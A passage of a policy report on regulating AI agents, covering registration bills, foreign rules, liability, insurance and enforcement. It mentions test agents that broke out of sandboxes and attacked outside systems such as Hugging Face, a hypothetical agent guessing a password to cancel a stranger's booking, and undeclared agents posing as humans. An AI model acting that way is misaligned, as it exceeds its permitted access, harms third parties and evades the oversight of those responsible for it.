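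The third part of the critique is political. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Goodman argues that some of the draft, especially the registration requirement, may assume a more independent FTC than the present one. A president who disliked a company could press the agency to delay the company's evaluation or find a reason to remove it from the register. The draft limits this risk by tying removal to a breach of specific duties. But those duties include acting as an ordinarily prudent person would, and a hostile official could probably find an agent among millions that had not done so.

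The same danger would be greater under a general permit, because a company that lost its permit would have to stop altogether. Under Warner's scheme, a company that lost its registration would lose guaranteed access to the biggest platforms but could continue elsewhere. This is a good reason to prefer registration to permits where it is enough.

Goodman thinks the bill could work despite the missing technology, because a law can push companies to develop auditing methods if the government can insist on them and support the work. A sensible version of the bill might therefore start with action logs and revocation, which engineers know how to build, and add loyalty verification once auditors have a method that works.

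### Mandatory tests before release

Neither disclosure nor Warner's register would address the break-ins of July 2026 very well, because those agents were not consumer products and did not apply for access to anything. Another of Warner's bills, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closer. According to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), it would set up a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment, and a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on the one in aviation.

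Of the five demands, a compulsory test is the closest to certification. It would be part of a permit only if the government could block a release after a bad result. How much it would help against incidents like OpenAI's would depend on when it applied. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at deployment could miss it. A rule requiring developers to run all their dangerous tests in the secure environment would cover such a model, but it would work only if the environment contained the model.

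The reporting system has a similar limit because companies can choose whether to report. A report can help other companies avoid a known mistake, such as an open internet connection in a test that is supposed to be closed. California requires car manufacturers to report, and the Cruise case shows why. The company had the full video but did not tell the regulator what it showed.

### A register for agents in general

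Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed registration and identification for autonomous agents generally, not only those that shop on large platforms. The model is company law, under which a business registers so that others can find out who is legally responsible for it and where to serve a lawsuit. The registrar does not first decide whether the business is a good one.

A general register would help the small hotel in Lisbon, which Warner's bill leaves out, if agents also had to show an identifier that matched their entry. Legislators would have to decide how to treat unregistered agents. Only giving websites the right to refuse them would change little, since websites already have that right. If operating an unregistered agent became an offence, registration would resemble a permit for anyone the registrar could refuse or remove.

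### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If a Dot wrote to the clerk in Lisbon about a late arrival, the clerk should be able to tell that the message came from software. The rule covers only direct interactions with people, so it does not require an agent to identify itself to the hotel's web server when it fills in the booking form.

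The Act also requires something closer to certification in areas it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit. As adopted, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. In many of these areas the provider may do the assessment itself, and it must usually enter the system in an EU database. An agent that screened job applicants could fall under these rules, while one that booked hotels normally would not. The classification depends on what a system is used for, so being able to act on other people's websites does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

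A separate EU law, the Digital Markets Act, requires the largest platforms to let other companies' products work with theirs. Goodman sees it as both a model for the access part of Warner's bill and a warning, because the EU has struggled to enforce that requirement against Meta and Apple.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit what their agents can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, and make specific people accountable. It also recommends giving agents identities so that organisations can control and trace them. The framework is voluntary, so organisations can run agents without following it, although other Singaporean laws still apply to what the agents do.

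China's rules are the strictest of the four. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies do this before launching a chatbot, so the process works much like a permit for the service. A consumer agent built on such a model could fall under the same rules.

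Unlike an agent permit, the Chinese review applies when an organisation offers generated content to the public in China, regardless of whether the software can log in, pay or send requests to other people's websites. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company could run an agent for its own purchasing department without going through the review, even if the agent visited thousands of outside websites a day.

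## Could liability and insurance do the work of a permit?

Even without a permit law, a court can make someone pay for harm an agent has done. Supporters of liability think this threat is enough, because an operator that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. The operator can also choose the cheapest way to do so without waiting for official approval. Harmless agents need no paperwork under this system. A permit authority would have to examine Muse before any shopper used it, while a court would examine only the errands that went wrong.

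The threat of liability works only if the law attributes an agent's acts to a person or company, and the victim can find that party and collect damages.

### Who answers for what software does

In law, an agent is normally a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Software can't agree to anything. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that judges often consult, which treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The *Restatement* limits this to the "present", so the rule could change as programs become more capable.

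Some scholars would instead make AI agents legal persons that could owe damages themselves. Kolt explains that this would deter very little because an AI agent doesn't by default value money or freedom, so neither a fine nor prison would give it a reason to behave. Developers could build agents that cared about their own money, but those agents would have a conflict of interest with their users. Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to people and firms without making it a legal person.

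In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law could locate, question, prosecute and replace. She adds that an AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position, and that making the agent a legal person would not supply one.

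Contract law dealt with part of the problem before AI agents existed. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite a Connecticut statute under which two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. They conclude that people who use a program to make a deal can't get out of it by pleading ignorance. Under such a rule, if the woman in Chicago let her assistant spend up to $400 on a flight and it bought a $372 seat on an inconvenient day, she would normally owe the fare.

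The seller is in a weaker position if it doesn't know who the buyer is. A human agent who conceals the buyer's identity becomes personally liable under the contract, so the seller can still collect from the agent. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai, a business law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, point out that software doesn't respond to such penalties. They think online payment systems protect the seller better. They imagine a historian who asks an agent for every reference to an obscure theory and sets no price limit. The agent tries to buy a book that two sellers' pricing programs have driven up to $24 million, but the historian's card company declines the payment.

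For smaller mistakes, the buyer can ask the card company for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Shops can also stop serving a company whose agents make purchases that lead to too many returns. These protections arose without a permit system, and they cover much of what can go wrong when an agent shops. They don't help when an agent harms someone without making a purchase.

### Air Canada's chatbot

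Companies have already tried in court to disclaim responsibility for their software, as Air Canada did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within a week, and did not get the refund.

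Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

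The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to somebody who reasonably relies on it and loses money. It therefore didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. A Chinese court did consider whether a chatbot can make a binding promise. According to City News Service, a chatbot gave a user named Liang false information and promised to pay 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, if the information was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court of first instance ruled that AI can't make a legally recognised expression of intent, so the promise was not a binding offer.

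American courts might instead consider apparent authority, a doctrine that can bind a business to an unauthorised promise if its own conduct led the customer reasonably to believe the promise was authorised. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the doctrine to a shop whose chatbot issued a code for an 80 percent discount. The customer paid a deposit on a large order, but the owner cancelled it and returned the deposit, so no court had to rule.

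All three chatbots spoke for the businesses that deployed them. The Air Canada ruling also doesn't bind other courts, and that chatbot only gave information. Still, the ruling's reasoning would fit an agent that deals with outsiders. Suppose a Dot emails the clerk in Lisbon that its user will pay for a late dinner, so the hotel keeps a cook on duty. It would be odd if the hotel could recover its costs only when a human assistant had sent the email.

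### Developer, operator or user?

Harm to a stranger raises harder questions than a broken promise. Suppose a Dot, sent to find a room under $200, guesses a hotel employee's password and cancels another guest's reservation to free a room. The user didn't ask it to do this, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it.

Ayres and Balkin would hold the people behind an AI agent to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, without asking what the agent intended. Many laws require intention, knowledge or recklessness, and a company could otherwise avoid them by using software that has no intentions. The law often requires proof of a guilty mind to protect people's freedom, for example so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't stop them from speaking, but a program has no such freedom to protect. This approach would suit OpenAI's July 2026 tests, in which nobody intended the attack on Hugging Face. A court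 would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to keep its agents in the sandbox.

Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, both the user and OpenAI could be liable in the hotel case. The user is in the position of a principal, and replacing a human assistant with software should not lower a person's duty of care. OpenAI has a duty as designer to build and train the agent carefully, and a duty as host to make the service reasonably safe. If different companies trained the model, adapted it and ran the service, each one's duty would depend on its role.

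Kolt is wary of dividing liability according to blame. A principal's liability for a human agent usually depends on how much control the principal had. If courts applied that rule to software, an operator could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. Kolt would look instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Relevant facts include who had the safety test results and who could change the agent's design. For a Dot, nearly all of these facts point to OpenAI rather than the user.

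Desai and Riedl object to treating software like a human agent. They think that describing programs as having intentions, as they say Ayres and Balkin do, could encourage companies to blame the program, as Air Canada did. If an agent harms an outsider, they would treat it as a possible case of product liability, the law on defective goods. The hotel's claim would then be against the company that made the agent. They also suggest that a statute could protect companies that pass rigorous tests, which would give companies a legal reason to seek certification.

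They acknowledge that product claims over software may fail, because software companies often disclaim liability in their terms and courts have been slow to impose a duty of care on them. A disclaimer is a stronger defence against the user, who accepted the terms, than against the hotel, which never saw them.

The three works agree more than their criticisms of one another suggest. Kolt also uses agency law mainly as a source of ideas, and Ayres and Balkin compare badly designed AI to a defective product. They differ most over the user, since Ayres and Balkin keep the user among those who may have to pay, while Kolt's test would usually shift the cost to a company. Kolt's approach seems fairer for a Dot, since the user can neither inspect nor retrain the model. It is harder to apply to a hobbyist who runs an open model on a laptop, because the hobbyist is best able to stop the agent but the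 model's developer has the money.

Both sides would also have to deal with foreseeability, because a negligent party normally owes damages only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Kolt doubts that this limit suits software this unpredictable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. For example, OpenAI could have foreseen that agents built to break into computers might attack any computer they could reach, even though it could hardly have predicted that they would improvise a message board.

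Agency law holds an agent with special skills to a higher standard, so a court might expect more of an AI agent built only to book travel than of a general assistant that also books it. Kolt warns that rich developers might then leave specialised agents to smaller companies, which could make less safe products and have less money to pay for any damage.

### When the threat is too weak

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compares liability with safety regulation on four points. Two often favour liability, because people who run a risky activity tend to know more about it than an authority does, and courts spend time only on cases that reach them. The other two favour regulation, because people who cause harm may be unable to pay for all of it or may never be sued, so the threat of having to pay may not make them careful enough.

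A victim might not sue for several reasons. They may not know who ran the agent, particularly if it used an anonymity network. They may not know that anything happened, or may notice only after the logs are gone. Even a known operator may avoid liability if each loss is small, because few people would sue over something like $31 worth of eggs.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that regulation can also fail to reduce risk by the right amount, because the regulator doesn't know enough about each party's risk. An authority might demand an expensive safeguard from a harmless shopping agent and overlook the one safeguard that a hacking test needs.

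### A $20,000 precaution

A simple example shows how much an operator's wealth matters. Suppose that an agent has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm in a year. For $20,000, its operator could isolate the agent's network and monitor it, which would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. Expected harm means the probability multiplied by the loss:

- without the precaution: 1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000
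- with the precaution: 0.2% × $10,000,000 = $20,000

The precaution costs $20,000 and prevents $80,000 of expected harm, so society is $60,000 better off if the operator takes it. An operator that would have to pay for all the harm would choose to take it.

Now suppose the operator has only $100,000. A court can't collect more than that, whatever the damage:

- without the precaution: 1% × $100,000 = $1,000
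- with the precaution: 0.2% × $100,000 = $200

The operator would spend $20,000 to save $800, so it skips the precaution. The precaution saves 0.8 percent of whatever the operator stands to lose, so the threat of liability works only if the operator has at least $2.5 million, the point at which the saving reaches $20,000.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the operator pays for harm even if it was careful. Under negligence, a careful operator owes nothing, so the precaution would remove its whole expected bill of $1,000 instead of $800 of it. That slightly strengthens the incentive and lowers the wealth an operator needs for the precaution to be worthwhile to $2 million, but an operator with $100,000 still skips it.

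The chance of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect on rich operators. Let *q* be the probability that a victim traces the operator and wins, and let *A* be the operator's assets, up to the full $10 million. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth taking if

0.008 × *q* × *A* ≥ $20,000.

A company with $10 million or more would therefore skip the precaution if *q* were below 25 percent. One with $5 million would take it only if it expected victims to succeed at least half the time.

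The problem depends on how much harm an agent can do compared with what its operator owns. A hobbyist with $100,000 whose agent can only spend $400 on flights could pay for most of its likely mistakes. If the same person ran an agent good at breaking into computers, it could do damage worth a hundred times what they own. A large company can also create the problem deliberately by running its agents through a subsidiary with very little money.

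### Insurance, bonds and developer liability

A legislature could try to restore the incentive by requiring insurance. If a policy had to cover the full $10 million and the insurer charged only the expected cost, the yearly premium would be $100,000 without the precaution and $20,000 with it. The operator would take the precaution, because spending $20,000 on it would cut the premium by $80,000.

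This works only if the insurer can check how careful an operator is. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken incentives when they can't. An insurer that couldn't tell careful operators from careless ones would charge both the same and pay for any accident, so an operator would save nothing by being careful, and even the original $800 incentive would disappear.

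An insurer could check some precautions fairly easily. It could try to load an outside web page from inside a sandbox, or require a spending limit that the bank enforces. It would have more trouble judging whether a new model was more likely than the old one to guess passwords. It might therefore exclude some uses or require a new assessment whenever the model changed. Its conditions would then resemble those of a permit, except that a private company would set them and the operator could look for another insurer.

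Compulsory insurance can change the operator's decision even if it covers less than the worst possible harm. In this example, with $5 million of cover, the amount California requires for testing self-driving cars, a careful operator would pay a premium $40,000 lower than one that skips the precaution. That saving is still more than the precaution costs. But if the harm happened, the victims could be left with $5 million of unpaid losses.

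A bond is money that the operator sets aside and loses if its agent causes harm. A $3 million bond would make the precaution worth $24,000 to the operator, more than its $20,000 cost, and no insurer would have to monitor the operator. But the operator would have to raise $3 million. *Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell, 2002) explains that people with more at stake are more careful, but that requiring them to hold assets keeps out some whose activity does more good than harm. Suppose a charity's agent brings $60,000 of benefits a year. After subtracting $20,000 for the precaution and $20,000 for the remaining expected harm, society would still gain $20,000, but a charity that couldn't raise the bond would have to give up the agent.

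A third option is to make the developer pay when the operator can't. A developer rich enough to pay the damages would count the full $80,000 reduction in expected harm, and might be able to build the precaution into software that many operators use. If one $20,000 improvement protected 50 such operators, it would prevent $4 million of expected harm.

But developers can't take every precaution themselves. A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, but can't make sure that a stranger isolates the computer the model runs on. It could require safeguards from paying customers, though people who download an open model may remove any that came with it. If developers had to pay for all the harm their models did in other people's hands, some would probably stop publishing open models. Operators who never had to pay a share would have little reason to be careful.

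| Rule | Saving from the $20,000 precaution | Does the responsible party take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, operator can pay $10 million | $80,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, operator has $100,000 | $800 | No |
| Negligence, operator has $100,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Compulsory $10 million insurance, insurer checks | $80,000 off the premium | Yes |
| Compulsory $10 million insurance, insurer can't check | Nothing | No |
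| $3 million bond | $24,000 | Yes, if the operator can raise the bond |
| Developer pays for all the harm | $80,000 | Yes, if the developer is able to take it |

### What insurers cover

An insurance requirement also works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover, and some have moved toward excluding AI instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add these to a business's general liability policy, and they would probably apply to most AI agents. Such policies mainly cover injury, damage to physical property, and a few other wrongs such as defamation. Many of the losses that agents cause, such as a copied database or a cancelled booking, may therefore not have been covered even before the exclusions.

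Other insurers sell separate cover for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers a business's legal costs and damages if an AI tool makes mistakes, but only if the tool performed worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. A business whose chatbot had given the wrong refund rule from the start might not be covered. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents, so an operator's certificate affects whether it can get cover.

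These products suit companies that want to reassure customers. A compulsory scheme would also have to cover operators whom no insurer wants, and insurers have little history on which to base their prices. Serious misbehaviour seems to be very rare overall but was common in UK AISI's hacking exercise, so an insurer that based its price on the wrong rate could go bankrupt or lose its customers. Liability insurance also generally excludes harm the insured causes on purpose, so victims of a criminal's agent could not rely on it.

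### Somebody to sue

Damages, insurance and bonds all depend on tracing an agent to an operator, so registration and identifiers can make liability work better even if nobody approves the agent beforehand. If a company with $10 million expects victims to trace it and win only one time in ten, the $20,000 precaution saves it just $8,000 in expected damages, so it skips the precaution. If an identifier and a register raised that chance to one in two, the saving would be $40,000 and the company would take the precaution.

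For a large company such as OpenAI, liability could do much of what a permit would. OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face within days, and it has money to pay for damage. But the threat of liability would not have prevented the attack if the staff who saw the June alarm didn't believe that the tests were dangerous, because liability only deters a company from taking risks it recognizes.

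Liability is least effective against a criminal who runs an open model through an anonymity network. It also fails to address small losses spread over many victims, such as the few cents that each of a thousand newspapers loses to undeclared agents, unless a public authority sues on behalf of them all. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* concludes that societies already divide risks between lawsuits and regulation in a broadly rational way, so it gives no reason to expect either one alone to handle every kind of agent.

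Some harms are also too large or too permanent for payment to repair. A court can't make published medical records private again, and if an agent shut down the computers of several hospitals, the damage could exceed any insurance policy the operator was likely to hold. In such cases the $20,000 precaution has to be in place before the agent runs, even if the operator would lose money by paying for it, and a permit could require that.

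## Could identification and permit rules be enforced?

A permit authority can impose the $20,000 precaution only on operators it knows about. The main objection to permits and mandatory identification is that criminals, foreign operators and people who run downloadable models at home would not comply, though honest companies would. On this view, the public would pay for the rules and still face the most dangerous agents.

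### Who would ignore the rules

Criminals would ignore a permit rule just as they ignore laws against breaking into computers. A foreign operator may obey its own country's law and be beyond the reach of an American court. A hobbyist may never have heard of the rule. Some well-known companies would also be tempted to hide their agents, as Perplexity allegedly did on Amazon.

If the rule were badly enforced and shops used the labels mainly to turn agents away, people whose declared agents kept failing might switch to undeclared ones. The register would then list mostly the agents that cause the least trouble.

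The objection is weaker for some harms than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, whose agents attacked outside systems during tests, are easy to find and would very probably obey a rule requiring them to isolate such tests. Even if only honest operators followed it, that rule could have prevented some of the worst incidents of 2026. It would do much less about deliberate attacks or undeclared agents that burden websites, unless somebody could recognise and stop those agents.

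### One wrong flag in six

Undeclared agents can pass for people, so websites have to look for statistical differences in how visitors behave. In an experiment, Wang and colleagues found that some detectors were much better at this than others.

Even an excellent detector makes many mistakes when most visitors are people. Suppose that a website receives a million visits, 50,000 of them from undeclared agents. Its detector catches 95 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the people:

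- agents flagged: 95% × 50,000 = 47,500
- people flagged: 1% × 950,000 = 9,500

The detector raises 57,000 flags, and 9,500 of them, or one in six, are wrong. It also misses 2,500 agents.

Whether that is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If the site shows each flagged visitor a puzzle, 9,500 people lose a few seconds, but an authority that fined those people would be punishing them for browsing a website. Even after a correct flag, the authority would still have to trace the agent to its operator.

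The proportion of wrong flags rises as undeclared agents become rarer, because the number of people stays the same:

| Undeclared agents among 950,000 human visits | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 9,500 | 67% |
| 500 | 475 | 9,500 | 95% |

The more operators obeyed a disclosure law, the less a website could rely on its detector to find the others. If operators disclosed nine in ten of the hidden agents, 5,000 would remain, and two in three of the detector's flags would be wrong.

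The site could require stronger evidence before it flags anyone. If that reduced the share of people wrongly flagged to 0.1 percent but caught only 80 percent of the remaining 5,000 agents, the detector would flag 4,000 agents and 950 people. About one flag in five would be wrong, and 1,000 agents would get through. Such a detector might be worth having, but its accuracy would not last, because operators have a reason to modify agents that get blocked.

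All these rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. Wang and colleagues compared their agents with 56 students. A detector that wrongly flagged none of 56 people could still have a true error rate of about 5 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent, a tester would need to try the detector on about 300 people and get no false flags.

### Four places to enforce a rule

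Most agents depend on a few large companies. A law could require those companies to check their customers, respond to complaints and cut off offenders, so a regulator wouldn't have to rely on each website to catch agents.

| Place | What it sees | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host, which rents out computers | The customer's account and payment details, and which addresses the computer contacts, but usually not the content of encrypted requests | Every agent on the customer's rented computers | Agents on home computers or with other hosts |
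| Model provider, which runs a model on its own servers | The user's instructions, whatever the agent sends to the model, and the model's replies | One task, by refusing it, or one customer, by closing the account | Downloaded models, and customers who buy through a reseller |
| Payment network | The seller, the amount and, through the bank, the cardholder | A purchase, either before or after it goes through | Agents that don't pay, and often whether a person or an agent made the purchase |
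| Large platform, such as a big shop or a company that filters traffic for many sites | Behaviour on the sites it runs or protects, and any account the agent uses there | Visits to those sites | Everything the agent does elsewhere |

The model provider is in the best position to recognise a bad purpose. If a user tells an agent to book forty hotel rooms and then cancel them all, the hotel sees only the bookings and the bank sees only the payments, but the provider sees the instruction. A dishonest user can split the job into tasks that look harmless, but the provider can still compare the account's activity over several days.

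American law can reach many of the companies that develop agents. In an early-2025 index of 67 agents, 67 percent of the developers were in the United States and 12 percent were in China, according to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025). Those figures count developers, not users, so they don't show how much agent traffic an American rule would cover.

A cloud host has a harder job because a computer that opens thousands of web pages might be running an agent, a search engine or a company's test of its own website. The host would therefore act mostly on complaints. A rule could require it to pass complaints to the right customer within a day and to suspend customers who ignored them. Such a rule would have helped the companies that Anthropic's models broke into, if those companies noticed the intrusion and the traffic came from a host bound by the rule.

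Payment networks already do much of what a permit would do when agents shop. For example, a bank can enforce a $400 limit on a flight to Lisbon whether or not the agent identifies itself as an AI.

Large platforms can act fastest because they can block visitors without anyone's permission. But they also have their own interests, as Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta show, and a law that relied on them for enforcement would increase their power over competitors.

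A hobbyist's agent avoids all four checks if it runs on a home computer, uses a downloaded model, buys nothing and visits only small websites. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows a different weakness. OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator, which put it in the best position to stop the agents, but it had misjudged its own alarm.

### When anyone can download the model

A developer can refuse to serve a customer, but it can't withdraw a model the customer has already downloaded or count on that model's safeguards. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effect.

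A November 2025 estimate put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The gap has since narrowed. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

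If that lag holds, a permit for hosted models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about half a year. For example, if a new model that was unusually good at finding software flaws were released in January to licensed operators only, anyone could download a similar one by about July. The delay would be valuable if software makers used the new model in the meantime to find and fix the flaws, but otherwise nearly worthless.

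A government could instead require approval before a developer publishes a model for download. That would be easier to enforce than a rule for every user, because few organisations can train a leading model. It would have to work the first time, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. Other countries would also have to cooperate, because an American rule would not stop a Chinese company from releasing its model.

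Running a model at home avoids only some of the checks on agents. The largest downloadable models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so many people run them on a rented cloud computer, and the cloud host can suspend their account. A shopping agent run from home still needs a payment card and an account with the shop. The remaining checks may be enough for the harms a hobbyist is most likely to cause, such as bad purchases and too many requests, but they aren't enough for a capable hacker with suitable hardware.

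### Rewarding agents that declare themselves

Websites could also offer benefits to agents that declare themselves, instead of trying to catch every hidden one. The Lisbon hotel might let agents that sign their requests skip its puzzles, search more often, or read prices from a plain page. Checking a signature doesn't require guessing who is human, so the hotel would not flag 9,500 people by mistake. Visitors that don't sign their requests would get the ordinary site.

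This works only if declaring gets an agent more access than hiding does. If 30 of 100 shops admit declared agents and 80 fail to notice hidden ones, an operator that cares only about access will hide its agent. Shops could make declaring more attractive by detecting more hidden agents or admitting more declared ones. Detection only has to make hiding a nuisance, so it can be less reliable than it would need to be to justify a fine. But if shops block every declared agent, as Amazon blocked Muse, declaring brings no reward. Senator Warner's bill would create one by law, though only on the largest platforms.

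Rewards should also grow with an agent's record. If a new identity received full access on its first day, a fraudster could make forty false bookings, abandon the identity and start again with another. The hotel could instead allow a newcomer two bookings a day and raise the limit after some months without complaints, so that an operator who misbehaved would lose the higher limit.

A thief who wants customers' passwords doesn't need a higher booking limit, so rewards don't directly stop the thief. But rewards can free the hotel's staff to concentrate on unsigned visitors. Telephone companies and email providers have tried similar ways of separating trustworthy senders from the rest, and their experience gives some idea of what would happen.

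### Signed telephone calls

American phone companies have had about five years to install a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN, which is supposed to stop callers from displaying false numbers. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The phone company that puts a call on the network signs a short record containing the caller's number, the company's name and a grade.
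2. The company chooses the grade. An A means that it knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means that it can't vouch for either.
3. The record travels with the call. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

A phone company needs a certificate to sign calls. It must also describe its defences against illegal calls in an FCC database, and other phone companies may accept calls only from companies listed there. The certificate serves as an identifier and the database as a register. If the FCC removes a company from the database, the company loses most of its access to the American phone network, much as if it had lost a permit.

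In September 2025, only 44 percent of the 9,242 companies in the database said they had installed the system throughout their networks, down from 47 percent a year earlier (Murray, Tracy and Mela, *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*). Part of the decline may be due to more honest answers. The FCC had introduced a $10,000 penalty for false entries in January, and two large providers changed their answers from complete installation to none. A register of agents based on self-attestation, as Warner's bill would allow, could also contain false entries.

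The share of signed calls is rising. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8 percent of the calls its customers received that month were signed, the highest share it has recorded. Its separate figures for the three grades add up to only 47.5 percent. That sum was 41.7 percent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, so it rose about six percentage points in eight months.

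Unwanted calls have not fallen in the same way. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates that Americans received about 50 to 55 billion robocalls in each of the five years to 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. Those totals include payment reminders and other calls that people may want. Telemarketing and scam robocalls alone rose from an average of 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025. Murray and colleagues note that the 2025 average was slightly above that for 2019, the year Congress passed the law that required signing.

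More recent figures are better. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a total of 48.7 billion robocalls for the preceding 12 months, the lowest since November 2022. Volume then rose in July to its highest level in a year, but ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that 2.13 billion of that month's calls were telemarketing and scam robocalls, well below the 2025 average.

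Complaints have fallen much further. The FTC received about 5 million reports of unwanted calls in fiscal 2021 and about 48 percent fewer in fiscal 2025, even though complaints rose that year. Some of the drop may come from fewer unwanted calls. Phone companies may also be blocking more calls before anyone hears them, or people may have given up complaining.

Signing alone probably doesn't explain the recent decline in robocalls. In August 2025 the FCC cut off 1,203 phone companies over deficient database entries, after cutting off 185 others earlier that month. Robocalls fell to a multi-year low in October, then increased in November and December. The timing suggests that the disconnections helped but doesn't prove it, because the FCC acted across the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group.

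### An A for a false number

The grades contain some information. In August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6 percent of the A-grade calls TransNexus measured, compared with 7.8 percent of the C-grade calls. But A is by far the most common grade, so about 39 percent of the signed robocalls had one. The ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed.

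A phone company earns money from the calls it grades, so it has a reason to grade them generously. One company, Lingo Telecom, gave an A to 3,978 calls that displayed false numbers and used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. It had relied on its customer's general assurance about the numbers. The FCC also quotes data from the company TNS on calls from invalid numbers. Some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8 percent of these calls, and smaller carriers to 57 percent. TNS says phone companies can now trust an A less.

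FCC commissioner Olivia Trusty called adherence to the system "at times" inconsistent (*Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026). In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring each phone company to check the owners, business address and regulatory history of any other phone company whose calls it accepts. The FCC considers this more practical than equally strict checks on callers, because its database lists 10,872 phone companies while the country has 471 million phone connections. One analysis submitted to the FCC attributed 80 percent of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers.

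State attorneys general also called on the FCC in September to require stricter vetting between phone companies (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies*). In November, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Sixteen groups have objected to the FCC's plans on privacy grounds (Techdirt, 2026, *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining*).

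Expelling a bad company can be difficult even when it is on a register. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that sets the conditions for signing calls, reviewed the phone companies that the FCC had removed from its database. It identified only 52 that might also lose their right to sign, and revoked that right for only a few. One reason is that a company may let one database entry lapse because it has another, perhaps under the name of an affiliate or owner. An agent register would need to record who owns each operator, or a banned operator could keep running agents under a sister company's entry.

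If agents follow the same course, large operators will sign first, some bad operators will sign too, and any grades operators give themselves will soon be too high. Cutting off a few companies could still prevent a lot of harm if those companies serve most of the abusive agents. The telephone figures can't show whether they do.

Enforcement would also be harder on the web than on the phone network. A call passes through phone companies, and each can refuse calls from an unlisted company. A web request can come from any internet connection, and the provider carries it without checking whether an agent sent it. If the Lisbon hotel refused every unsigned request, it would lose nearly all its human guests, because their browsers don't sign requests either.

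### Authenticated email

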